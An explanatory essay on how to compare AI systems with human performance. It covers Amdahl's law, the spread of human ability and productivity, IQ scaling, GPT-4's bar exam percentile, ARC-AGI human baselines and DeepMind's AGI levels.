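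People cannot make copies of themselves, even when the work is easy to divide. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between what the senses take in and what behaviour uses would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. He called the reason they can't "a deep mystery".

### Amdahl's law

Bostrom calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. But if the work included a week-long chemical reaction, it would still take at least a week. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. In general, if a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

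Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a machine can do 80 per cent of it 30 times as fast. Those eight hours of work now take 16 minutes and the other two hours are unchanged, so the whole job takes 2 hours and 16 minutes, which is about 4.4 times as fast. Even if the machine did its part instantly, the job would still take two hours, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

| Share of the job sped up | Whole job, if that share is 30 times as fast | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
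|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times as fast | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.4 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 12 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 23 times | 100 times |

If a machine does 80 per cent of a job, doubling its speed from 30 to 60 times human speed raises the overall speedup only from 4.4 to 4.7. Extending its share to 95 per cent, while keeping its speed at 30 times, raises the overall speedup to 12. These figures come from Amdahl's law, which assumes that the remaining work doesn't change. In practice that work may grow, because faster coding can create more code for people to review, or shrink, because people may drop steps that are no longer worth their time.

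In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide some evidence on how much of a speed-up remains by the end of a job. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

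| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan. Such reports are compatible with a 30 per cent increase in releases. If writing code took a quarter of the time needed for a release and became 17.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law would predict an increase of about 31 per cent. Choosing a different share would have fitted a different result, so this match doesn't confirm the law. Testing it would require separate data on how developers divide their hours. Lines of code are also a poor measure of speed, since an AI tool may use more lines than a person would for the same function.

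Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means they are poor substitutes. If AI-written code became ten times cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 1.8 times as much of it for each hour of their own work. As in Amdahl's law, even unlimited automation of an early stage produces a limited gain in final output.

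The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the estimates are less secure than those from a randomised experiment, although adopters and their matches followed similar trends beforehand. The count of releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a major new product, and the study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use. The study also measured use in four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data cannot yet distinguish between these explanations.

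## How much people differ in ability and in output

The more people differ in ability, the more it matters whether a machine is compared with the average person or the best one. Studies of physical traits and simple skills have found that the highest and lowest measurements among 1,000 people rarely differ by more than about three to one. Studies of programmers and scientists have reported differences of 28 or 50 to one. Much of the gap between these findings comes from what each study measured and which people it compared.

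### Wechsler's range ratio

Wechsler searched the published literature of his day for data on how people differ and found about ninety usable sets of measurements. The smallest covered about 200 people, and the largest gave the heights of 96,239 American soldiers. The measurements included physical traits, such as heart weight and length of pregnancy, and skills, such as tapping, sorting cards and running 60 metres.

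To measure spread, he imagined 1,000 people ranked from lowest to highest and divided the 999th person's result by the 2nd's, which he called the range ratio. He left out the lowest and highest results to allow for errors in extreme values. He avoided the standard deviation because few of his data sets followed a bell curve.

Where the data do roughly follow a bell curve, one measure gives the other. The 2nd and 999th people then lie about three SDs below and above the mean. If m is the mean, s the SD and c the coefficient of variation, s/m, the range ratio is

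(m + 3s)/(m − 3s) = (1 + 3c)/(1 − 3c).

A coefficient of variation of 10 per cent therefore gives a ratio of 1.3/0.7, or 1.86. The table lists ratios that the psychologist William Stephenson quoted in his 1936 review of Wechsler's book, and the coefficient of variation each would imply.

| Measure | Range ratio | Implied coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 | 4% |
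| Height | 1.28 | 4% |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 | 7% |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 | 10% |
| High jump | 2.02 | 11% |
| IQ | 2.30 | 13% |
| Body weight | 2.44 | 14% |
| Card sorting | 2.50 | 14% |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 | 19% |

The review gives the soldiers' extreme heights as 152.6 and 164.9 cm, but their ratio is only 1.08. A ratio of 1.28 would make the greater height about 195 cm, so 164.9 is probably a misprint.

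The figure for body temperature has a different problem, because the zero of the Celsius scale is set by convention. If the 2nd and 999th people have temperatures of 36.2 and 37.6°C, the ratio is 1.04 in Celsius but only 1.005 in kelvin.

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is commonly believed. Stephenson was struck by how small the ratios were and by how they grew with the complexity of the ability. He was less sure about Wechsler's search for a natural constant behind them. Wechsler had earlier suggested that the ratios between people reach at most 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. In the book, more of his ratios than chance would explain fell near 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, successive powers of 1.26. But a range ratio depends on how many people are lined up, and Wechsler chose 1,000. If he had taken the corresponding two people from a million, who lie about 4.7 SDs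 from the mean, the ratio for pulse rate would have been 2.8 instead of 1.86.

### How much runners differ

According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest people run twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

The second figure, a ratio of four, compares a champion with people who cannot run a mile at all. The men's record for the mile is 3 minutes and 43 seconds, so someone at a quarter of that speed takes nearly 15 minutes, which is a brisk walk at about 6.5 km/h. The champion is 2.7 times as fast as someone who jogs the mile in ten minutes.

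The fastest humanoid robots of 2026 ran 11 to 14 per cent faster than the human record holders, but human runners differ from each other by far more than that. A robot that much faster than the record holder would be more than twice as fast as a mediocre sprinter.

### Why the ratio for IQ is an artefact

In Wechsler's results, IQ falls between the high jump and body weight, but it is a different kind of number because test makers choose its average and spread. On most modern tests these are 100 and 15. With those values, the 2nd and 999th of 1,000 people score about 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6.

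If the test makers rescored the same answers to a mean of 500 and an SD of 100, the two people would score 200 and 800, a ratio of 4.0. With a mean of 1,000 and an SD of 15, the ratio would be 1.09. The test makers can produce any ratio above 1 by changing where zero falls on the scale, without changing anyone's intelligence.

Some people in online discussions about AI have made the same mistake. They argue that a person four SDs above the average is 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person, because 160 divided by 100 is 1.6, and conclude that the human range is narrow. On the scale with a mean of 500, the same person scores 900 and is "1.8 times" as intelligent. A person two SDs below the average scores 0.7 times the average on the first scale and 0.6 times on the second. Changing the scale doesn't change anyone's rank. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 30,000 scores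 at least four SDs above the mean on either scale.

### Stephenson's "units of amount"

Stephenson thought that Wechsler could have found much larger ratios if he had looked further. His example was an intelligence test that about 400 students took each year for entry to University College London. The test lasted two hours, with a limited time for each question, and he gave the scores of the 2nd and 999th persons as 50 and 400. That is a ratio of 8. (A single year's candidates could not include a 999th, so he may have pooled several years or used the terms loosely.)

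The stronger candidate answered eight times as many questions, but that ratio depends on which questions the examiners set. Suppose both candidates answered the same 40 easy questions. If the examiners had left those questions out, the scores would have been 10 and 360, a ratio of 36. If they had instead added 300 questions that both candidates could answer, and allowed enough time to answer them, the scores would have been 350 and 700, a ratio of 2.

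Stephenson acknowledged that the result depends on "what one takes to be 'units of amount'". He added that a longer exam with more questions would widen the gap further. The difference between the scores would grow, but the ratio would stay at 8 if both candidates kept working at the same rates.

On a hard enough test, the range ratio is undefined because the 2nd person in 1,000 scores zero and the ratio divides by that score. AI Impacts mentions a round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The entrants who scored zero were presumably still better at mathematics than most of the population.

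Stephenson accepted Wechsler's ratios for the body and expected much larger ones for the mind. His example supports this only weakly, because his ratio of 8 depends on the choice of questions as much as Wechsler's 2.30 depends on how IQ tests are scored.

### Shockley's eight hurdles

Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in output. Two decades later, the physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, described how that could happen.

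Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted scientists' publications and found that some published at least fifty times as fast as others. He contrasted this with the much smaller differences in how fast people run a mile or speak. The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, explains the model behind Shockley's best-known calculation. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles:

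1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with the changes the journal asks for.

If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to the product p₁p₂…p₈. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every hurdle publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much as average. If the eight abilities added instead of multiplying, that person would publish only 1.5 times as much. A single weakness can remove most of this advantage. A scientist who is 50 per cent better at seven hurdles but has a tenth of the average chance at the eighth publishes 1.5⁷ × 0.1, or about 1.7, times as much as average.

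The logarithm of the product is a sum of eight terms, so output is roughly lognormal if the abilities are independent. Shockley found this distribution in his data.

The model can also reconcile Shockley's large differences in output with Wechsler's small differences in ability. Suppose each of the eight abilities is lognormal with a range ratio of 2.5, the figure for card sorting. If the abilities are independent, the range ratio for output is 2.5 raised to the power √8, or about 13, because few people are strong or weak at everything. If each person is equally good at all eight, it is 2.5⁸, or about 1,500. A correlation of only 0.18 between each pair of abilities gives about 50, enough to produce a fiftyfold difference in papers.

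Shockley did not measure the eight abilities separately, so this explanation is only a possibility. Readers of McGill's essay proposed another, the Matthew effect, in which early success brings scientists more money, collaborators and attention, and these help them publish more. They also objected that scientists can share the hurdles. A poor writer with good ideas can find a co-author who writes well, so a publication count partly measures skill at choosing colleagues.

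### The 28-to-1 programmers

In 1966 E. E. Grant and Harold Sackman had 12 experienced programmers write and debug two programs. Each programmer debugged one program at a terminal that responded at once, and the other on a system that returned results after two hours. On one of the programs, the slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug it and the fastest took 6. This ratio of 28 to 1 became a famous measure of how much programmers differ.

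Dickey pointed out in *Programmer Variability* (1981) that the slowest and fastest programmers had not done the same job. The slowest worked in machine language and waited two hours for results, whereas the fastest used a high-level language at a terminal. After allowing for language, system and experience, Dickey attributed a range of only 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt made fewer exclusions in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (1999). Separating the two systems reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out machine-language users reduced it to 9.5 to 1.

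Nobody has settled whether this discredits the popular idea of the "10x programmer". *Origins of 10X*, a reply from the software consultancy Construx, concedes the experiment's flaws but defends the tenfold claim. Laurent Bossavit, whose criticism Communications of the ACM summarises, found flaws in many of the other studies. One timed how long people took to finish and another counted the lines of code they wrote, so the two studies measured different things.

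Prechelt thought that 12 programmers were too few and that comparing the best with the worst was the wrong method, since a larger group will always include somebody a little slower. He collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks. In most groups, the typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. The SD was about half the mean. The figures are rough, because many participants recorded their own times and some finished sooner by doing worse work. But they agree with a 1984 field study by Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, in which 166 professionals from 35 organisations did the same task and the ratio between the halves was 1.9.

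A single distribution can produce both sides of the argument. Suppose the working times are lognormal, with an SD of half the mean.

| Comparison | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Middle of the slower half to middle of the faster half | 1.9 |
| Middle of the slowest quarter to middle of the fastest quarter | 3.0 |
| Slowest of 12 people to fastest | 4.7 |
| Slowest of 100 people to fastest | 11 |
| Slowest of 1,000 people to fastest | 21 |

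Claims that programmers differ twofold and that they differ tenfold could therefore describe the same people. In a company with 100 programmers, tenfold is about right for the difference between the best and the worst, but too large for the difference between the best and the average.

A comparison can also use the wrong end of the distribution. Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) reports that programmers took between 3.8 and 63 hours to solve a task in Java, a ratio of 17. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the 50th. Third Bit concludes from such figures that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. But the 90th percentile of working time appears to belong to a slow programmer, so the 3.7 shows how much longer slow programmers take than the median programmer, not how much faster good ones are.

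Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, avoided some of these problems. He analysed 21 programming tasks and counted a solution only once it worked and met an acceptable standard. He also studied productivity, the inverse of working time. Using the inverse changes some measures of spread. If three programmers take 2, 3 and 10 hours, the coefficient of variation is 71 per cent in hours per task but 53 per cent in tasks per hour. The ratio of the highest value to the lowest is 5 in both cases.

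The coefficient of variation for productivity averaged 55 per cent, and the more productive half of developers produced 2.44 times as much per hour as the other half. About 30 per cent of the variance came from variation in each developer's own results from one occasion to another. Without that share, the coefficient of variation for lasting differences between people is about 46 per cent. Jørgensen found no sign that the strongest developers pulled further ahead with experience, so the Matthew effect explains these differences poorly, even if it helps to explain Shockley's.

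### Output in ordinary jobs

Arguments about genius focus on unusual jobs, but *Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compared the spread of output across many occupations. It corrected for measurement error, which makes workers seem to differ more than they do, and for restriction of range, which makes them seem to differ less because employers reject some of the weakest applicants and dismiss some of the weakest workers.

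After these corrections, the SD of output was 19 per cent of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs. The last figure is close to Jørgensen's figure for programmers. The figures for sales jobs were considerably larger.

The bell-curve formula for the range ratio stops working for such wide spreads. At 32 per cent it gives a ratio of 49, and at 48 per cent the second-lowest person in 1,000 would have negative output. The next table therefore treats output as lognormal.

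| Job complexity | SD as a share of mean output | Range ratio | Workers who produce at least twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 3.1 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Medium | 32% | 6.5 | 1 in 114 |
| High | 48% | 15 | 1 in 25 |

A machine that produces twice as much as the average worker would outproduce nearly everyone in a simple job. In a complex job, a department of 100 people would probably include a few who produced as much.

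### Are the best workers in a class of their own?

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that the normal curve, or bell curve, is the wrong model for performance. They compared how well a normal curve and a Pareto distribution, or power law, fitted each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Extreme results are much more common under a Pareto distribution than under a normal curve.

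Under a power law, each time the output threshold is multiplied by a given factor, the number of people who reach it falls by a constant factor. For example, if the share of people who produce more than x is proportional to 1/x^1.5, each fourfold increase in x leaves one-eighth as many people. Under a bell curve, each fourfold increase would reduce the number by a larger factor than the one before.

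O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. They defined a researcher's performance as the number of papers published in the field's top five journals over nine and a half years. The Pareto curve fitted better than the normal curve in every field, and the normal curve's average misfit was nearly two billion times as large.

This is strong evidence against the normal curve for these counts, but much weaker evidence for the power law. The study included only people with at least one paper in those journals, so the lowest possible score was 1. It left out everyone who had tried and failed to publish there, and everyone who had published only elsewhere. A symmetrical curve was unlikely to fit the remaining counts. mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015) makes the general complaint in its title that the result depends on how performance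 is defined.

O'Boyle and Aguinis also excluded workers whom only a supervisor had rated. They had a good reason, since companies often tell supervisors to fit their ratings to a bell curve, and a bell curve in those ratings would not be evidence that performance follows one. But the exclusion left them with occupations in which a few people can win most of the prizes, votes or publications.

Their two curves did not include the lognormal, which also has a long upper tail. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a careers organisation's informal review of research in several disciplines, says that lognormals and power laws are notoriously hard to tell apart and that the lognormal usually seems to fit better. Jørgensen compared six types of distribution and found that the best fits for his programmers were the lognormal and a power law with a cut-off tail, which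 makes extreme results rarer than a pure power law does.

80,000 Hours prefers to measure the share of total output that the top people produce. In many regular jobs, the top 10 per cent produce about a quarter of output and the top 1 per cent produce 3 to 4 per cent. At the other extreme, about 1 per cent of the founders in a sample of start-ups from the investor Y Combinator held 80 per cent of the total equity value. These shares depend partly on whether serving more customers takes more work, as it does for a hairdresser but not for an author whose book sells more copies.

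A long tail in output does not show that ability has a long tail. A lottery produces a few very large wins even though every ticket has the same chance. Small differences in reliability can also lead to large differences in output when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins the work. A person who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts, while one who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 12 per cent, a threefold difference.

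Luck probably doesn't fully explain differences in output, at least in science. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. It concludes that future output is probably heavy-tailed in some important fields, but less so than past output suggests.

### Which spread can anchor a comparison?

For tasks with a natural unit, such as card sorting and running, people's results can serve as the reference for both a ratio and a gap in standard deviations (SDs). IQ scores can serve as the reference for a percentile, and for a gap in SDs if one accepts the spacing of the scores, but never for a ratio.

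For output in most jobs, both the ratio to the average and the percentile are informative. Because the upper tail is long, SDs of the logarithm of output are a better measure of gaps than SDs of output itself. A ratio between two stated percentiles, such as the 90th and the 50th, is safer than a ratio to the best person, which grows as more people take part.

The SD is an unreliable unit if output follows a power law with a heavy enough tail. In the example above, where the share of people falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, a sample of a million people would typically have an SD three or four times that of a sample of 1,000, because it includes rarer and more extreme cases. The same machine's lead over the same population would therefore be only a quarter to a third as large when measured in the larger sample's SDs.

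Output also depends on circumstances as well as ability, and a machine's circumstances may be quite different from a person's. A scientist with fifty times a colleague's publications may owe part of that lead to a larger laboratory, well-chosen co-authors and early luck. An AI system that produced papers at the same rate as that scientist would not necessarily have the same scientific ability. Comparing their ability would require giving both the same problems and the same help, then judging the results.

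## IQ points, standard deviations, percentiles and the people behind them

Intelligence tests give everyone the same problems under the same conditions, as a fair comparison of ability requires. But an IQ score shows a person's place among other people, so it means little without knowing who those people were. The same is true of percentiles and gaps measured in standard deviations.

### From ranks to IQ points

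The first IQ scores were ratios of ages. In the 1900s the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A child who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had a mental age of ten. Later testers divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 125.

This ratio doesn't work for adults, because test scores stop rising with age. A 40-year-old who did as well as a typical 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50. Even for children, the same IQ could be common at one age and rare at another. Suppose the ratios had an SD of 12 points among six-year-olds and 20 among twelve-year-olds. About one in 2,300 six-year-olds would reach 140, compared with one in 44 twelve-year-olds.

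Wechsler, who collected the range ratios described earlier, dropped the division by age in the adult test he published in 1939. Slightly simplified, modern test makers work as follows:

1. They give the test to a norm sample, a group of people chosen to resemble the country's population.
2. Within each age band, they rank people by the number of points they scored.
3. They find the place on a normal curve that has the same share of people below it. Someone who beats 84 per cent of the age band is placed one SD above the mean.
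4. They multiply the number of SDs by 15 and add 100, which gives this person an IQ of 115.

Age still affects a person's IQ, but only by determining which age band they are compared with. If a raw score of 52 is higher than the scores of 84 per cent of 30-year-olds and 95 per cent of 75-year-olds, it gives an IQ of 115 at 30 and 125 at 75. The date of the norm sample also matters, because average scores rose by about three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. A person compared with a sample tested 20 years earlier could gain about six points without answering any more questions correctly.

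IQ scores follow a bell curve because test makers scale them to fit one. Scaling them to a lopsided curve would keep everyone's rank but change the gaps between scores, so the 15 points from 100 to 115 may not represent the same difference in ability as the 15 points from 130 to 145.

### How rare each score is

What an IQ score does convey is rarity, as long as the curve holds.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | Percentile | People at or above this level | Expected number among 8 billion |
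|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 84 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 2 | 130 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 3 | 145 | 99.87 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 4 | 160 | 99.997 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 99.99997 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 99.9999999 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

The lower rows are calculated, not measured, because nobody has ranked a billion people. If an age band contains 200 people, the top scorer is at about the 99.75th percentile, which corresponds to an IQ of 142. To assign a higher score, the test maker has to extend the curve beyond the people tested. Assigning a machine an IQ of 300 means extending it much further.

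Percentiles compress the top of the range. The first SD above the mean covers 34 percentile points, while the step from three SDs to four covers only an eighth of a point, even though scores above four SDs are 43 times as rare as scores above three. Suppose an AI system starts three SDs below the human mean and gains one SD a year. Its percentile would go from 0.1 to 2, 16, 50, 84, 98 and 99.9. A chart of these percentiles would show a steep rise in the middle and then a plateau, even though the system improved at a constant rate.

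A percentile cannot show improvement beyond the best person in the group. The robot Tiangong Ultra was already faster than every human sprinter when it cut its 100-metre time further, so its percentile could not rise.

### GPT-4's bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays.

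Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, tried to find out which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with. OpenAI's technical report gave no source for GPT-4's percentile, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez found a chart that nearly matched the claim, from the Illinois exam of February 2019, on which a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July.

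He then compared the same 298 points with other groups. All the percentiles are approximate.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 or 48 | 69 | 15 |

Readers can check the calculation behind the last two rows. First-time candidates average 287.6 points, which is 10.4 below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of this group, or 0.3 SDs above the average, which implies an SD of about 34 points. With that SD, about 30 per cent of first-time candidates fall below 270, the usual pass mark, and another 32 per cent score between 270 and 298. GPT-4 therefore outscores 32 out of every 70 candidates who passed, or about 45 per cent. The results section of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*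 gives the same figure, so the 48 in its abstract may be a slip.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and uses New York's pass rate to estimate the SD. The researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Yet the 90th and 62nd percentiles don't contradict each other, because they describe different groups. The mistake was reporting the first without saying that it came from a group made up mostly of people who had failed before.

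The score is also less certain than it looks because of how the essays were marked. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, but the lawyers who marked the essays had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. If they were too generous by 9 points, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th, though it would still have passed comfortably.

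Even the comparison with people who passed is an imperfect measure of GPT-4 against lawyers. Candidates gain almost nothing from scoring far above 270, so many probably stop preparing once they expect to pass. Multiple-choice questions also have little to do with a lawyer's daily work. Martínez thinks the essays are closer to it, which makes the 15th percentile on the essays the figure in the table that is hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's claim.

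### What counts as human level on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To measure human performance, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 members of the public with varied occupations. They reported several results:

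- People solved 62 per cent of the 13,405 test grids they attempted, including many from puzzles that the researchers later discarded.
- They solved 66 per cent of test grids when the researchers pooled all human evaluations.
- They succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts when the researchers grouped the results by puzzle.
- At least two people solved every puzzle in the final set, so as a group, people solved 100 per cent.

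An AI system that solved 80 per cent of the puzzles would be above human level by three of these measures and below it by the last. In May 2025 the choice of measure hardly mattered, because the best models that Chollet and colleagues listed scored 3 per cent. It matters a great deal now because AI systems have become much better at this family of puzzles.

The figure of 100 per cent reflects how the puzzles were selected. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts, which removed the puzzles that nobody solved. This is a sensible way to show that the puzzles are fair, but it doesn't show that any one person could solve them all. An average session covered only 26 of the 1,848 test grids.

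A group can score far higher than its members. If ten people each solve 40 per cent of a set of puzzles, and their failures are independent, about 99 per cent of the puzzles will be solved by at least one of them. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online attempted each puzzle from the first version of the test, with three tries each, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. Ten brilliant people could produce that result, but so could ten average people who failed on different puzzles. There is separate evidence about individuals on that version, since two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

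The "expert" score on MMLU, a quiz covering dozens of academic subjects, raises the same problem. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* reports that non-specialists score 35 per cent and experts score 90 per cent in their own fields. No expert works in all of those fields, so 90 per cent is the score of a team of specialists. A model that reached it would match the team on that quiz and answer more questions correctly than any single member.

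In one respect, the choice of people mattered less for ARC-AGI-2 than for the bar exam. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between a person's results and their occupation, technical experience or mathematical background, which they take as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving. The finding may not hold for people who would never volunteer for a 90-minute puzzle session.

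### Time, pay, practice and tools

The same people can also score differently under different conditions. Chollet and colleagues paid participants $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Someone who did the same puzzles unpaid would have much less reason to persist with a hard one.

Time limits affect people more than machines. A bar candidate has six hours for 200 multiple-choice questions, or 1.8 minutes each, and presumably gets some wrong through haste. GPT-4 had no such pressure. On ARC-AGI-2, the time people need is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the test's successor, gives about 5 minutes for the same puzzles and about 30 seconds for the first version. The second version therefore takes people about five or ten times as long as the first, depending on which estimate is used.

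Bar candidates spend weeks on practice questions. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a prompt with worked examples, and Martínez measured how much such prompts changed GPT-4's multiple-choice results.

| | Bare question | Detailed prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| Percentile among July candidates | 70 | 95 |
| Percentile among first-time candidates | 64 | 87 |
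| Percentile among those who passed | 48 | 82 |

A gain of less than 9 percentage points in correct answers moved GPT-4 from the middle of the successful candidates to their top fifth. The detailed prompt seems the fairer comparison, since every serious candidate has seen sample questions before the exam. But a user who types in only the question gets the performance in the first column.

Tools and memory can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive games, all of which people were able to solve. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with software that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Six months earlier, every leading model had scored below 1 per cent. R&D World reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with different software, which preserved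 its hidden reasoning between calls.

The lower figure is better for comparing AI models with each other, because the higher one relied on software specific to OpenAI. The higher figure is arguably better for comparing a model with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

The games can also be scored by the number of actions used, which still distinguishes between players when everyone succeeds. R&D World reports that in a run with OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. This doesn't show how Astra compares with the best players, who may have needed far fewer actions than the median.

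### Faults in human baselines

Romero and colleagues draw on a review by Wei and colleagues (2025) of human baselines, the human results that researchers compare with those of AI systems. The review found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models tested on different sets of questions, and results reported without measures of uncertainty.

A small sample is more misleading when its uncertainty isn't reported. Suppose 20 people average 70 per cent on a test, with an SD of 15 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 63 to 77, so we can't conclude that a model scoring 74 beats the average for people like these. With 400 people, the interval would run from 68.5 to 71.5, and the model's lead would be clear, at least if its own score were stable. But even the larger sample wouldn't support a claim about adults in general if all 400 people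 were graduate students.

Comparing scores from different question sets causes a less visible error. Researchers often give people only some of a benchmark's questions because participants' time is expensive. If people average 70 per cent on 50 questions that happen to be easy, and a model averages 68 per cent on all 500, the model may still outperform people on those 50. Scoring the model on the same 50 questions would show whether it does.

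Several of these faults would be easier to spot if developers reported how they had tested people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- how the human test differed from the AI test
- what resources people could use, and under what conditions they worked
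- why there is no human comparison, if there is none, and what the developer used in its place.

A standard like this exposes a weak baseline but can't strengthen it. For example, a developer who tested five colleagues would satisfy the first item by reporting that.

### DeepMind's levels and its 2026 protocol

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by the share of people they outperform. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It sets five levels above "no AI":

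| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of people |

"Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing in English is adults who are literate and fluent in it. This leaves much room for judgement. GPT-4's bar exam result would be "Expert" if the skilled adults were the February candidates, but below "Competent" if they were the people who passed.

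Researchers can test only a sample of people, so the score needed to reach the top level depends on how many they test. If scores follow a bell curve with the mean and SD of IQ, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, the best of 1,000 about 149 and the best of 10,000 about 158. A system could therefore lose its "superhuman" status just because researchers tested more people.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also written for Google DeepMind, sets out a more detailed procedure. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI system on each faculty, using tasks it has not seen. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools, and calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.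 Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, March 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of five of the faculties.

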